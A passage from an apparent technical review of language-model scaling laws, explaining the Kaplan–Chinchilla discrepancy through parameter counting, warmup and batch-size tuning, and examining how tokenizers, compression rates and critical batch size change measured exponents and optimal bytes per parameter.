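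Matching the decay moved the exponent from 0.602 to 0.571 and brought the points closer to a straight line. Most of the gap to 0.50 remained, so matching the decay is not sufficient to produce the Chinchilla result. It isn't necessary either, because the final setup reaches 0.497 with no decay.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, came to the same conclusion independently, with much smaller models. They trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters under four schemes:

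| Scheme | Allocation exponent |
|---|---|
| One constant learning rate for all models | 0.58 |
| Best constant learning rate for each model | 0.49 |
| Best learning rate, one cosine decay per model (as in Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.46 |
| Best learning rate, six runs per model with decays of different lengths (as in Hoffmann and colleagues) | 0.49 |

Switching from the Kaplan learning rate schedule to the Chinchilla one raised the exponent slightly, whereas the explanation based on learning rate decay predicts that it would fall. Choosing a good learning rate for each model mattered more than the choice of decay schedule.

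A learning-rate schedule includes warmup as well as decay, and Hoffmann and colleagues' passage can be read as attributing the discrepancy to both, which would make them half right. Porian and colleagues reject this reading because the passage's only evidence is an experiment that varied the decay and kept the warmup fixed. Other researchers had also understood the claim to be about decay. Decay lowers the loss substantially, and by more at larger budgets, but it does so for large and small models alike, so it has little effect on which size is best.

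### Batch size, learning rate and β₂

The last correction concerns the batch size and the learning rate, which Porian and colleagues had so far kept the same for every model. With batches of 524,288 tokens, the size Kaplan and colleagues used for most of their runs, a small model on a small budget gets only a few hundred updates, which is probably too few. Here too, a low-budget run can get more updates by training a smaller model on more text. Kaplan and colleagues knew about this problem, and their correction for it lowered 0.88 to 0.73.

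Porian and colleagues instead searched for good settings directly, using 642 runs with six models of up to 221 million parameters. They fitted trends to the best batch size and learning rate, then used those trends to choose settings for all 16 model sizes. The smallest model got batches of about 41,000 tokens and a learning rate of 0.013, while the largest got batches of 1.3 million tokens and a learning rate of 0.0024. At 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest model receives about 2,500 updates with these settings instead of 200.

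They also had to adjust β₂, a setting of the AdamW optimizer. AdamW scales each update using a running average of recent squared gradients, and β₂ determines how many steps that average covers, roughly the last 20 at 0.95 and the last 100 at 0.99. Small batches give noisy gradients, so the average needs to cover more steps. With β₂ fixed at 0.95, small batches performed poorly, and the best batch size for small models no longer followed the trend. Porian and colleagues used 0.99 for models of up to 149 million parameters and 0.95 for larger ones.

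With these settings, the exponent was 0.497 (95 percent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.50). When extended to Chinchilla's compute budget, the fitted line gives a model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's actual size.

### How an omission changes an exponent

Pearce and Song explained the discrepancy almost entirely on paper, using only what the two original studies had published. Their argument begins with the shape of a transformer. If width and depth grow in proportion, the 12 × (layers) × (width)² parameters in the layers grow as the cube of the width, but the embedding grows only in proportion to the width. The embedding therefore grows as the cube root of everything else. Writing N for the parameters without the embedding and N_T for the total,

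N_T = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

The constant comes from Chinchilla's list of models, which had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. When Pearce and Song let the data choose the power as well, they got 0.34, very close to one third. The two parts are equal at about 10 million parameters each. Here is a model on either side of that point:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters without the embedding | 1 million | 1 billion |
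| Embedding | 4.75 million | 47.5 million |
| Total | 5.75 million | 1.05 billion |
| Embedding's share of the total | 83% | 4.5% |
| Best amount of text, everything counted | 168 million tokens | 23.7 billion tokens |
| Apparent best amount, embedding left out | 1.5 billion tokens | 25.8 billion tokens |

The last two rows follow from the Chinchilla equation with Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted constants. When everything counts, the best balance between size and data satisfies α·A/N_T^α = β·B/D^β, as derived earlier. Now suppose that a researcher holds 6ND fixed and leaves the embedding out of N, while the loss still depends on the total. Adding 1 percent to N uses up 1 percent of the counted compute, but it makes the whole model less than 1 percent larger, because the embedding grows more slowly. Call the actual growth s percent. The condition becomes

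s·α·A/N_T^α = β·B/D^β, where s = (N + embedding/3)/N_T

For the small model, s is 0.45. Adding text appears more effective than enlarging the model, because the compute for a 1 percent increase in model size yields only a 0.45 percent increase. The apparent best amount of text therefore rises by a factor of s^(−1/β), which is 8.9. For the large model, s is 0.97, and the apparent best amount of text rises by only 9 percent.

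The same loss equation gives two different exponents for model size against compute, depending on whether the embedding is counted. Without the embedding, the model grows 1,000-fold from the first column of the table to the second and its training text grows about 17-fold, so compute grows about 17,000-fold and the exponent is log 1,000 / log 17,000, or 0.71. With everything counted, the model grows 182-fold and its text 141-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.51.

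When embedding parameters are left out of the count, the best model size no longer follows a single power law in compute, and the exponent instead varies with model size. For extremely small models, where nearly all parameters are in the embedding, the loss falls with N as though α were a third of its value, and the exponent is β/(α/3 + β), or 0.76. The exponent rises above 0.76 for models of around a million parameters, then falls towards 0.51. A straight line on a log-log plot will still fit part of the curve well, but it will be wrong outside that part.

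To imitate the Kaplan study more closely, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla equation to generate artificial training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, not counting the embedding. The fitted exponent was 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the published ones. Leaving the embedding parameters out of the count also affects the loss exponent. A straight line fitted the artificial losses well, with a slope of 0.066 to 0.069, compared with the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues reported before correcting for batch size.

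The simulation applies the Chinchilla equation to models far smaller than Chinchilla's. Its smallest model has about 440,000 parameters in total, a hundredth of the smallest in Chinchilla's list, and the equation may not hold at that size. The five real models that Pearce and Song trained give the simulation some support. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embedding. But these are very unusual language models. The smallest has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and only 0.8 million parameters, so its width can't be more than about 16, and its context length was only 16 tokens.

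### Counting in other experiments

Barkeshli and colleagues found that, in a different setting, most of the gap comes from whether embedding parameters are counted. They trained two-layer transformers, with widths from 64 to 2,048, on 100 tokens of text at a time. When they included the embedding parameters, the optimal model size and amount of data grew with compute at almost the same rate (the ratio of the exponents was 0.94). Without those parameters, the exponent for model size was 0.742. They got both results without changing the learning-rate schedule, but they suggest that schedules may matter more for deeper networks.

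The agreement with Kaplan and colleagues is weaker than it looks. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the exponents for model size and data should add up to 1, but in these experiments they are 0.742 and 0.386, which add up to 1.13. If both are scaled down to add up to 1, the exponent for model size is 0.66. The embedding also makes up an unusually large share of these models. With two layers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, it has roughly 97 percent of the parameters at the smallest width and still has half at the largest. Warmup was always 2 percent of the run, so the experiments did not have the Kaplan study's warmup problem. They show that counting alone can produce a gap of about the right size, but they don't show that warmup made no difference in 2020.

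Li and colleagues tested separately whether it matters if the embedding is counted in the parameter count N and in the compute C, which Porian and colleagues had changed together. They fitted scaling laws with the embedding left out of N, out of C, or out of both, using their own models, which had 12 million to 1 billion parameters, and Porian and colleagues' models with tuned settings. Leaving it out of C had very little effect on either dataset. Leaving it out of N changed the result substantially for Porian and colleagues' models, and the difference grew with scale. Li and colleagues reported no such effect for their own models, which cover nearly the same range of sizes, so the embedding's share of the parameters can't be the only cause.

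The result for C doesn't rule out uncounted compute as the cause, because Li and colleagues mainly used Approach 3. That method fits loss to N and D, and uses compute only afterwards, to work out the best size for a budget. In an IsoFLOP analysis, compute determines which runs are compared, so an error in C can distort the result more. The embedding lookup also takes almost no compute, so leaving it out of C should change little under any method, but the output head can't safely be left out.

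*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, 2026) shows how much an exponent can change when only the method of counting parameters changes. In spiking models, units send each other all-or-nothing spikes, as nerve cells do, with the aim of saving energy. Saunders, Ren and He trained models of 58 million to 1 billion parameters at four budgets between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The embedding and output head were separate matrices that together held 15 to 67 percent of the parameters.

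| Parameters counted | Allocation exponent, Approach 2 | Allocation exponent, Approach 3 | Tokens per parameter, smallest to largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers only | 0.748 | 0.745 | 25.1 to 4.7 |
| Layers and output head | 0.624 | 0.644 | 9.2 to 4.1 |
| Layers, output head and embedding | 0.556 | 0.595 | 4.9 to 3.5 |

The same runs give an exponent close to Kaplan's or close to Chinchilla's, depending on how N is defined. A straight line fits about equally well with each definition, with an R² of roughly 0.996, so the quality of the fit doesn't help us choose one.

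Saunders and colleagues, who prefer the total count, go too far in concluding that their apparent departure from 0.50 is largely an artifact of counting. They set the length of each run using the count with layers and output head, which is the closest of the three to the real compute, and counting N differently afterward doesn't change the amount of text in a run. On that count, the best amount of text grew from about 0.68 to 2.6 billion tokens while compute grew 33 times, an exponent of 0.38. If model size and data had grown equally, the text would have grown nearly sixfold instead of about fourfold. Adding the embedding to N brings the exponent for model size closer to 0.50 but doesn't change how much the text grew. The best model size may really have grown faster than the best amount of data, or the cause may be the batch size, which was the same for all the models. It is hard to tell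 with only four compute budgets. On the total count, the exponent is 0.454 using the first two budgets, 0.537 using the first three and 0.556 using all four.

### Order and scale

How much of the gap each cause explains depends partly on the order of the corrections. Porian and colleagues tested one alternative order by using the tuned settings with the long warmup restored and the output head uncounted, and got an exponent of 0.717. Tuning therefore has a similar effect in either position, lowering the exponent by 0.12 if it comes first (from 0.835) and by 0.11 if it comes last (from 0.602 to 0.497). The 0.717 figure is also close to Kaplan and colleagues' corrected value of 0.73, so their correction for batch size seems to have worked, though it left the warmup and output head problems in place. Porian and colleagues point to a 2020 study by Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI, which covered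 images and other kinds of data as well as text. It too tuned its smaller models, omitted the head and used a long warmup, and its exponents were also around 0.73.

Nobody tested the head and warmup corrections in the reverse order, so their shares are harder to separate. Pearce and Song's calculation attributes the whole difference between 0.50 and 0.73 to counting, while Porian and colleagues' experiment found that counting and warmup contribute similar amounts. Both results can be right if the two effects don't add up, and they probably don't. Each makes small models trained on a lot of text look best at low budgets, so when one is already present, the other adds less distortion. Counting is the better-supported cause because its effect has reappeared in several sets of runs with sensible warmups. The evidence on warmup comes only from Porian and colleagues, though it covers larger models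 and two datasets.

Porian and colleagues' tuning could also have favored models near the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, because they chose their settings using runs at that ratio. To check, they used losses recorded earlier in the same runs to estimate the losses that ideal settings for each ratio would have achieved. Using these estimates changed the exponent by less than 0.032 and moved it away from Kaplan and colleagues' value. Settings chosen on RefinedWeb also worked on OpenWebText2, and for the 901-million-parameter model they beat all twelve alternatives tried.

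The experiments are small. The largest compute budget in the fit is about a hundredth of the largest in Hoffmann and colleagues' IsoFLOP analysis, and Chinchilla's budget is about 23,000 times the largest in the fit. The confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.50 covers noise in the losses but does not account for the possibility that the line bends between the fitted budgets and Chinchilla's. The prediction came very close to Chinchilla's size, but this is only modest evidence for the extrapolation, because Hoffmann and colleagues chose that size from their own scaling law.

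All three problems shrink as models grow, because the head becomes a negligible part of the network, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of the run, and the loss becomes less sensitive to batch size and learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues would probably have found a lower exponent if they had used the same methods on larger models. In this respect, Hoffmann and colleagues' second reason, the difference in scale, has held up better than their first, although they had a different mechanism in mind.

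Even with careful counting, the exponent may not be 0.50 for every way of training a transformer. Barkeshli and colleagues also tried maximal update parameterization (µP), a set of rules for adjusting initial values and learning rates as a network gets wider. When they counted the embedding, they got a preliminary allocation exponent of about 0.42, which would mean that data should grow faster than model size. The models had two or four layers, and the batch size and text length also differed from their other experiments, so µP may not be the only cause.

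## How does the tokenizer change the result?

Scaling studies usually measure training data in tokens, and the length of a token depends on the tokenizer. Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighboring symbols that occurs most often in a sample of text. Each merge adds a token to the vocabulary, and the process stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose. A larger vocabulary contains longer tokens, so it needs fewer of them to represent the same text.

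The compression rate is the average number of bytes per token. In English, nearly every character takes one byte. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) reports a compression rate of 3.7 for the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 2 and 4.4 for that of Llama 3, which has a vocabulary four times as large. A trillion bytes of text is therefore about 270 billion tokens for Llama 2 and 227 billion for Llama 3.

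### Comparing losses across tokenizers

Losses per token are not comparable between tokenizers, because a longer token contains more text and is harder to predict. A model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of 10.4 nats with a vocabulary of 32,000 and 11.8 with one of 128,000. *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained models that differed only in their vocabularies, and those with a higher loss per token tended to do better on benchmarks.

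Researchers therefore convert the loss to bits per byte:

bits per byte = nats per token / (bytes per token × ln 2)

*The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large public dataset, reports that GPT-2's tokenizer produces 0.29335 tokens per byte of that dataset, or 3.41 bytes per token. A loss of 2.0 nats per token is then 2.0 / (3.41 × 0.693), or 0.85 bits per byte, where dividing by 0.693 (ln 2) converts nats to bits. Suppose a second model has a loss of 2.5 nats per token, but its tokenizer averages 4.57 bytes per token on the same text. Its loss is 0.79 bits per byte, so it predicts the text better than the first model, even though its loss per token is higher.

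Bits per byte measures the tokenizer and the network together. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, calculated it for untrained models that give every token the same probability, and the score still varied with vocabulary size. The best score came from a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens for English web text, 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian.

In trained models too, a better (lower) score in bits per byte doesn't always mean better benchmark results. *Objective vs. Search* (Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel, 2026) compared tokenizers that build a vocabulary by merging with ones that start from a very large vocabulary and remove tokens. Merging gave fewer bits per byte in most settings but no consistent advantage on a test of grammar. Schaeffer and Koyejo analyzed one network that other researchers had trained with 85 different tokenizers. On four benchmarks,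 the correlation between bits per byte and benchmark score ranged from +0.02 to −0.30, while a strong relationship would have been close to −1. The scores were noisy, which would weaken any correlation, but the least noisy benchmark had the weakest correlation.

### Keeping one tokenizer throughout

If every run in a study uses the same tokenizer, the choice between tokens and bytes affects only the constants of the scaling law. Let R be the compression rate, so that D tokens are R × D bytes. Converting the Chinchilla equation to bytes and bits gives

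bits per byte = E′ + A′/N^α + B′/(bytes)^β

where E′ = E/(R ln 2), A′ = A/(R ln 2) and B′ = B·R^β/(R ln 2). Both powers are the same as before, so the allocation exponent and the loss exponent don't change either.

The constants depend on the tokenizer, so values of E from different studies are comparable only after conversion to a common unit, such as bits per byte. If Chinchilla's 32,000-token tokenizer compressed text as well as Llama 2's, which is the same size, the refitted E of 1.82 nats per token would be 0.71 bits per byte.

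Changing the tokenizer requires new training runs, and the algebra does not guarantee that these will give the same exponents. Kaplan and colleagues expected a new tokenizer to multiply the loss by an overall factor, which would leave the exponents unchanged. They chose an equation that allowed for such a factor and noted that its scale constants therefore had no fundamental meaning.

### Vocabulary size and model size

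A larger vocabulary affects the compute needed for a given text in two ways. It reduces the number of tokens, but it also enlarges the output head, which the model uses at every token. Tao and colleagues wrote the trade-off as

C ≈ 6 × (N_layers + V × width) × characters × f(V)

where N_layers is the number of parameters outside the embedding and output head, V is the vocabulary size and f(V) is the number of tokens per character. They trained a series of BPE tokenizers and found that f(V) = 0.0064 (ln V)² − 0.1581 ln V + 1.2047 fitted them closely. Putting two of their model sizes into the formula gives the compute per character, relative to a vocabulary of 16,384:

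| Parameters in the layers | V = 4,096 | V = 16,384 | V = 96,256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 million | 1.03 | 1 | 1.70 |
| 2.87 billion | 1.20 | 1 | 0.93 |

The largest vocabulary increases the small model's compute per character by 70 percent, because the output head has more parameters than all the layers combined. Of the three vocabularies, it requires the least compute per character in the large model.

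To find the best vocabulary, Tao and colleagues trained models with 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters in their layers, each with ten vocabularies from 4,096 to 96,256 tokens. They measured data in characters and used a normalized loss, the average of

−ln [p(token given the preceding text) / p(token)]

where p(token) is how often the token occurs in the corpus. This measures how much the model gains by using context instead of only knowing which tokens are common.

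In the IsoFLOP analysis, the best number of parameters in the output head grew as C^0.42, while the number in the layers and the amount of text both grew as C^0.50. Tao and colleagues required those last two exponents to be equal, so the 0.50 is not independent support for Chinchilla. All three of their estimation methods gave larger vocabularies for larger models, with best sizes of 37,000 to 43,000 tokens for a model of 3 billion parameters and 212,000 to 231,000 for one of 70 billion. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has a vocabulary of only 32,000.

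The study tested its predictions on models with 2.87 billion parameters, comparing the usual vocabulary of 32,000 tokens with the predicted best size at equal compute. The average score on seven benchmarks rose from 43.2 to 43.9 percent with a vocabulary of 24,000 for a short run, from 47.9 to 48.5 with 35,000 for a run of Chinchilla proportions, and from 50.3 to 51.6 with 43,000 for a long run. The gains are small, and the study didn't test the vocabularies above 200,000 that it recommends for the largest models.

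### Very small models

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the output head was larger than the rest of Porian and colleagues' smallest model. A smaller vocabulary largely avoids this. For example, a network with 4 layers and a width of 144 has about 1 million parameters in its layers. Reducing its vocabulary from GPT-2's 50,257 tokens to 2,048 cuts the output head from 7.2 million parameters to 0.3 million, and the head's share of the compute in matrix multiplications from 88 percent to 23 percent.

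In *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026) chose a vocabulary of 2,048. They argued that with the standard vocabulary, they would have measured the effect of an oversized output head along with the behavior of the network. Their main experiments used models of only 0.25 to 2.03 million parameters, not counting the embedding, to test a published rule for setting the learning rate and batch size below its original range, which started at 59 million parameters. They didn't test how much the standard vocabulary would have distorted their results, because they used GPT-2's tokenizer only to check that their software worked.

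A small vocabulary also makes the losses impossible to compare directly with those of larger models that use a standard tokenizer, so Romanyukov and colleagues compared only the best settings and their exponents. Converting the losses to bits per byte would put them in the same unit, but the small models would still differ from the large ones in tokenizer as well as size.

Models much larger than 2 million parameters also have this problem. In the models of *Leviathan* (2026), which have roughly 250 to 400 million parameters, the embedding matrix holds 20 percent of the parameters with a vocabulary of 50,000, 30 percent with 100,000 and 50 percent with 200,000.

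### Changing compression without changing the vocabulary

With BPE, researchers normally raise the compression rate by enlarging the vocabulary, so the effect of compression is hard to separate from that of the extra compute used by a larger output head. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) separated the two with the Byte Latent Transformer, introduced earlier by Pagnoni and colleagues. This model reads and predicts single bytes, so its vocabulary has only 256 entries. A small encoder combines the bytes into groups called patches, a large transformer runs once per patch, and a small decoder turns the transformer's output into byte predictions.

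A separate byte-level language model estimates how uncertain the next byte is, and a new patch starts wherever that uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The first letter of a name is hard to predict, so it often starts a patch, and the more predictable letters after it usually stay in that patch. Raising the threshold makes the patches longer without adding parameters.

Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 988 of these models, with 50 million to about 7 billion parameters, at compression rates of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 bytes per patch. The compute budgets ranged from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Every model had a context of 8,192 bytes, so longer patches didn't increase the amount of text in the context. They measured loss in bits per byte.

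At each budget and compression rate, they used an IsoFLOP curve to find the best amount of text, then fitted

best number of bytes ∝ C^p × R^q

The value of q indicates which unit to use. If q were 1, the best number of bytes would grow in proportion to R, so the best number of tokens would stay the same. If q were 0.5, the ratio of the best number of bytes to the best number of parameters would stay the same as R grew. The fit gave q = 0.479, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.458 to 0.500. At a fixed budget, doubling the compression rate therefore raises the best number of bytes by 39 percent and the best number of parameters by 43 percent, but lowers the best number of tokens by 30 percent.

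The best ratio was about 60 bytes per parameter at every compression rate, counting only the parameters of the large transformer. A developer who changes tokenizers should therefore keep bytes per parameter the same. With a tokenizer that averages 4.57 bytes per token, the usual 20 tokens per parameter is about 91 bytes per parameter. At 8 bytes per token, 91 bytes is about 11 tokens. Keeping to 20 tokens per parameter would mean 160 bytes per parameter, or 75 percent more text.

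The evidence for a constant ratio is stronger than the evidence for any particular value. If Chinchilla's tokenizer compressed text as well as Llama 2's, its 20 tokens per parameter would be about 74 bytes per parameter. That is closer to 60 than 91 is, but the two studies also used different text and training settings. The ratio may also change slowly with compute. The fitted p was 0.475, with an interval that excludes 0.5. At the fitted value, a thousandfold increase in compute would lower the best number of bytes per parameter by 29 percent.

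### The best compression rate

Limisiewicz and colleagues then compared the best losses at each compression rate. For the byte-latent models, the loss was lowest at about 4 bytes per patch. The fitted optimum fell slightly as compute grew, from 3.69 bytes at 10²⁰ FLOPs to 3.33 at 2 × 10²¹.

They also trained 320 models with ordinary tokenizers, known as subword tokenizers. They lowered the compression rate of Llama 3's BPE tokenizer by disabling 75 or 90 percent of its vocabulary, but kept the output head the same size. They got a higher rate by using SuperBPE, which can merge several words into one token, and a very low one by treating every character as a token.

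The table gives the best losses in bits per byte. The last column is the slope of a straight line between the smallest and largest budgets shown, on logarithmic axes and without subtracting an irreducible loss.

| Tokenizer | Bytes per token | Loss at 10¹⁹ FLOPs | Loss at 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs | Loss exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1.01 | 1.268 | 0.903 | 0.064 |
| BPE, 90% disabled | 3.71 | 1.082 | 0.847 | 0.046 |
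| BPE, 75% disabled | 4.16 | 1.071 | 0.847 | 0.044 |
| BPE | 4.57 | 1.064 | 0.848 | 0.043 |
| SuperBPE | 6.16 | 1.068 | 0.858 | 0.041 |
| Byte-latent | 1 | 1.179 | 0.874 | 0.056 |
| Byte-latent | 4 | 1.103 | 0.848 | 0.049 |
| Byte-latent | 12 | 1.160 | 0.884 | 0.051 |

Kaplan and colleagues expected a change of tokenizer to multiply the loss by a constant factor. This holds fairly well for the three versions of BPE but not for characters. The character models' loss was 19 percent higher than that of ordinary BPE at the smallest budget and 6 percent higher at the largest. Their vocabulary had 148,000 characters, so they had to run a large output head for almost every byte of text, which takes a smaller share of the compute as the layers grow. Their loss exponent is the highest in the table only because their loss was so much higher than BPE's at small budgets, so a poor tokenizer can make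 a model seem to scale well.

### Changing the tokenizer as models grow

The allocation exponent can also change if the compression rate rises with model size. Suppose that bytes and parameters should grow equally. Compute is 6 × N × bytes / R, so N² grows in proportion to C × R. If R grows as C^t, then

N* ∝ C^((1+t)/2)

and the number of tokens grows as C^((1−t)/2). Suppose a study enlarged its vocabulary from 4,096 to 96,256 tokens while compute grew a hundredfold. By Tao and colleagues' formula, the average token would lengthen from 3.0 to 4.3 characters, making t about 0.08. The study would find an allocation exponent of 0.54, even though the number of parameters per byte never changed.

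In practice the effect is likely to be much smaller. Tao and colleagues recommend a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens for a model of 3 billion parameters and at least 356,000 for one of 300 billion, but the larger vocabulary lengthens the average token by less than 10 percent. Over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, this raises the exponent from 0.50 to about 0.505.

### Should larger models have larger vocabularies?

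Tao and colleagues' recommendation implies that compression should rise with scale, whereas Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the best compression rate falls. Limisiewicz and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the output head. When compression rises only through a larger vocabulary, small models do better with low compression because the smaller vocabulary gives them a smaller head. That advantage disappears as models grow, which makes it look as if larger models benefit from more compression. They also point out that Tao and colleagues gave every model the same context length in tokens, so models with larger vocabularies had more text in context.

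The measure of loss may also matter. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that Tao and colleagues' normalized loss is the model's bits per byte minus the bits per byte of a model that knows only token frequencies, multiplied by the number of bytes per token. Longer tokens therefore get a better score for the same improvement per byte, although a larger vocabulary can also improve the frequency model, which reduces the advantage. Tao and colleagues had defended their measure by showing a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. When Schaeffer and Koyejo removed a confounding factor, the correlation with bits per byte fell to 0.057, and the best vocabulary differed between the two measures at every model size.

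The case for ever longer tokens is weak, but a large vocabulary may still be useful for other reasons. In *Over-Tokenized Transformer*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave models separate input and output vocabularies and enlarged only the input one, adding entries for sequences of several tokens. Training loss fell in proportion to the logarithm of the input vocabulary's size, and their models matched ones twice as large. The larger vocabulary added almost no compute because the output head stayed the same size.

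### Other languages

Bytes are not a universal unit either, because languages differ in how many bytes they need to express the same thing. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained separate byte-latent models on five other languages at 10²⁰ FLOPs. They also made an artificial version of English by inserting a meaningless byte between each pair of adjacent real bytes.

| Language | Bytes for the same content, relative to English | Best bytes per parameter | Best bytes per patch |
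|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 62 | 3.7 |
| French | 1.2 | 58 | 4.2 |
| Vietnamese | 1.4 | 61 | 5.1 |
| Arabic | 1.6 | 76 | 4.6 |
| Russian | 2.0 | 96 | 5.7 |
| Hindi | 2.6 | 96 | 8.1 |
| English with extra bytes | 2.0 | 91 | 7.0 |

If only the information in the text mattered, the artificial English would have needed twice as many bytes per parameter as the original. It needed about one and a half times as many, possibly because the encoder and decoder have to process the extra bytes. The figure of 60 bytes per parameter therefore applies to English and shouldn't be assumed for Russian or Hindi. For models trained on all six languages together, the best ratio was about 70 to 78 bytes per parameter for every language, but the best patch length varied from 3.4 bytes for English to 6.3 for Hindi.

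### How far the results apply to ordinary tokenizers

The advice to keep bytes per parameter constant carries over well to subword models. Their values of p (0.501) and q (0.446) were close to the byte-latent values, and their best ratio at 10²⁰ FLOPs was 59 bytes per parameter. The estimate is less precise, but the confidence interval for q (0.387 to 0.506) still excludes 1, the value that would make tokens the right unit.

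The best compression rate is much less certain. For subword models at 10²⁰ FLOPs, one fit gives 5.36 bytes per token and another gives 4.11. Limisiewicz and colleagues prefer the second because the character models' poor results distorted the first. They tested no subword tokenizer between 1.01 and 3.71 bytes per token, the range where the optimum should move as compute grows. Extrapolated to 10²⁴ FLOPs, their subword equation gives a best rate of about 1.3 bytes per token and their byte-latent equation gives 2.6. In the direct comparison at the largest budget, disabling 90 percent of the BPE vocabulary improved the loss by only 0.0013 bits per byte.

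A developer who wants to reduce inference compute has a reason to choose longer tokens, because the model then processes a text in fewer steps. Pagnoni and colleagues compared byte-latent models with 6- or 8-byte patches to smaller BPE models that used the same inference compute. At about 2.1 × 10⁹ FLOPs per byte, the BPE models did better until training reached about a trillion bytes, and the byte-latent models did better after that. Limisiewicz and colleagues found an advantage for shorter patches, but their training stopped well before that crossover. At the same inference compute, their model with 4-byte patches beat a larger one with 8-byte patches by 70.6 to 68.6 percent on a test of commonsense reasoning. Training takes about three times as much compute per byte as inference, so their budget of 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs covered only about 320 billion bytes.

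Limisiewicz and colleagues used one learning rate and a batch of 2 million bytes for every model. With ordinary BPE, that batch is about 440,000 tokens, not much less than the batch size that distorted Kaplan and colleagues' results for small models. Limisiewicz and colleagues' budgets were mostly larger, which should reduce the problem, but they didn't check whether tuning the learning rate and batch size would change the best ratio or the best compression rate.

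## How do batch size and learning rate change the measured rate?

Batch size and learning rate can change a measured loss exponent when they suit some of the models in a study better than others. If bad settings make every run use twice the compute it needs, the curve of loss against compute shifts to the right on logarithmic axes but keeps its slope. If they train only the small models poorly, the left end of the curve rises, and loss seems to fall faster with scale than it would with good settings. If they train only the large models poorly, loss seems to fall more slowly.

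### Critical batch size

Each update uses a gradient estimated from one batch of text, and the estimate is noisy because the batch is only a sample. When the batch is very small, the noise is much larger than the gradient, so doubling the batch roughly halves the number of updates a run needs. Doubling a very large batch doubles the computation per update for almost no benefit, because the estimate is already accurate.

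McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described this trade-off with one equation. Let S be the number of updates and D the amount of data that a run needs to reach some chosen loss. S_min is the fewest updates that could reach it, with enormous batches, and D_min is the least data, with tiny ones. Then

(S/S_min − 1) × (D/D_min − 1) = 1

They defined the critical batch size as B_crit = D_min/S_min. To bring in the actual batch size B, write x for D/D_min − 1. The equation makes S/S_min equal to (1 + x)/x, so B, which is D/S, equals x × B_crit. Hence

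D = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

For a model of a given size, compute is proportional to data, so the run also uses 1 + B/B_crit times the minimum compute.

| Batch size, relative to critical | Data and compute, relative to minimum | Updates, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.2 |

McCandlish and colleagues derived the equation from a simplified theory and tested it on eight tasks, including image recognition, language modeling and computer games. The ratio of noise to gradient predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude. The gradient shrinks as the model improves, so this ratio rises during training, and the critical batch size rises with it.

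For language models, Kaplan and colleagues found that it depended on the loss L alone:

B_crit ≈ 2 × 10⁸ / L^4.76 tokens

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimates that the critical batch size doubles each time the loss falls by 13 percent. Its formula gives about 94,000 tokens at a loss of 5 and 1.1 million at a loss of 3. The paper's usual batch of 524,288 tokens would use 6.6 times the minimum compute needed to reach a loss of 5, but only 1.5 times the minimum for a loss of 3.

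### From wasted compute to a wrong exponent

Suppose that loss really falls as C^(−0.050) when no compute goes to waste, and that this minimum compute grows a thousandfold across a study. The loss then falls to 71 percent of its starting value. Suppose also that every run has the same batch size, which costs 6 times the minimum compute at the small end and 1.25 times at the large end. The compute that the researchers record grows by only

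1,000 × 1.25/6 = 208 times

and the exponent they measure is ln(1/0.71)/ln 208, or about 0.065. It is 30 percent too high, although every loss and every compute figure in the study is correct.

In this example the critical batch size grows twentyfold, but Kaplan and colleagues estimated that it grows only as C^0.24, or about fivefold for a thousandfold increase in compute. At that rate, an overhead of 6 times would fall to about 2 times, and the measured exponent would be 0.060. Their own exponent fell from 0.057 to 0.050 when they corrected for batch size by dividing the compute of each run by 1 + B/B_crit.

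A study can make the opposite error by tuning the learning rate on a small model and using it for all the others. The best learning rate usually falls as models grow, so this one would be too high for the large models. When Porian and colleagues trained their 901-million-parameter model at four times its best learning rate, the loss was 2.991 instead of 2.943. If loss falls as C^(−0.050), making up that difference takes about 38 percent more compute. The same proportional increase in loss at the top of a thousandfold range of compute would turn a true exponent of 0.050 into a measured one of 0.048.

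### What tuning did to the loss curve

Poor settings can raise the loss much more at small compute budgets. Porian and colleagues plotted the best loss at each budget after each correction they made to the Kaplan setup. At the smallest budgets, shortening the warmup lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats per token, and so did tuning the batch size, learning rate and β₂. Neither change made much difference at the largest budgets.

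Their budgets spanned a factor of 2,048. If loss falls from 4.54 to 3.10 over that range, a straight line between the two points on logarithmic axes has a slope of 0.050. If the loss at the smallest budget were half a nat higher, the slope would be 0.064. An uncorrected warmup or an oversized batch that added this much loss could therefore raise the loss exponent by about a quarter.
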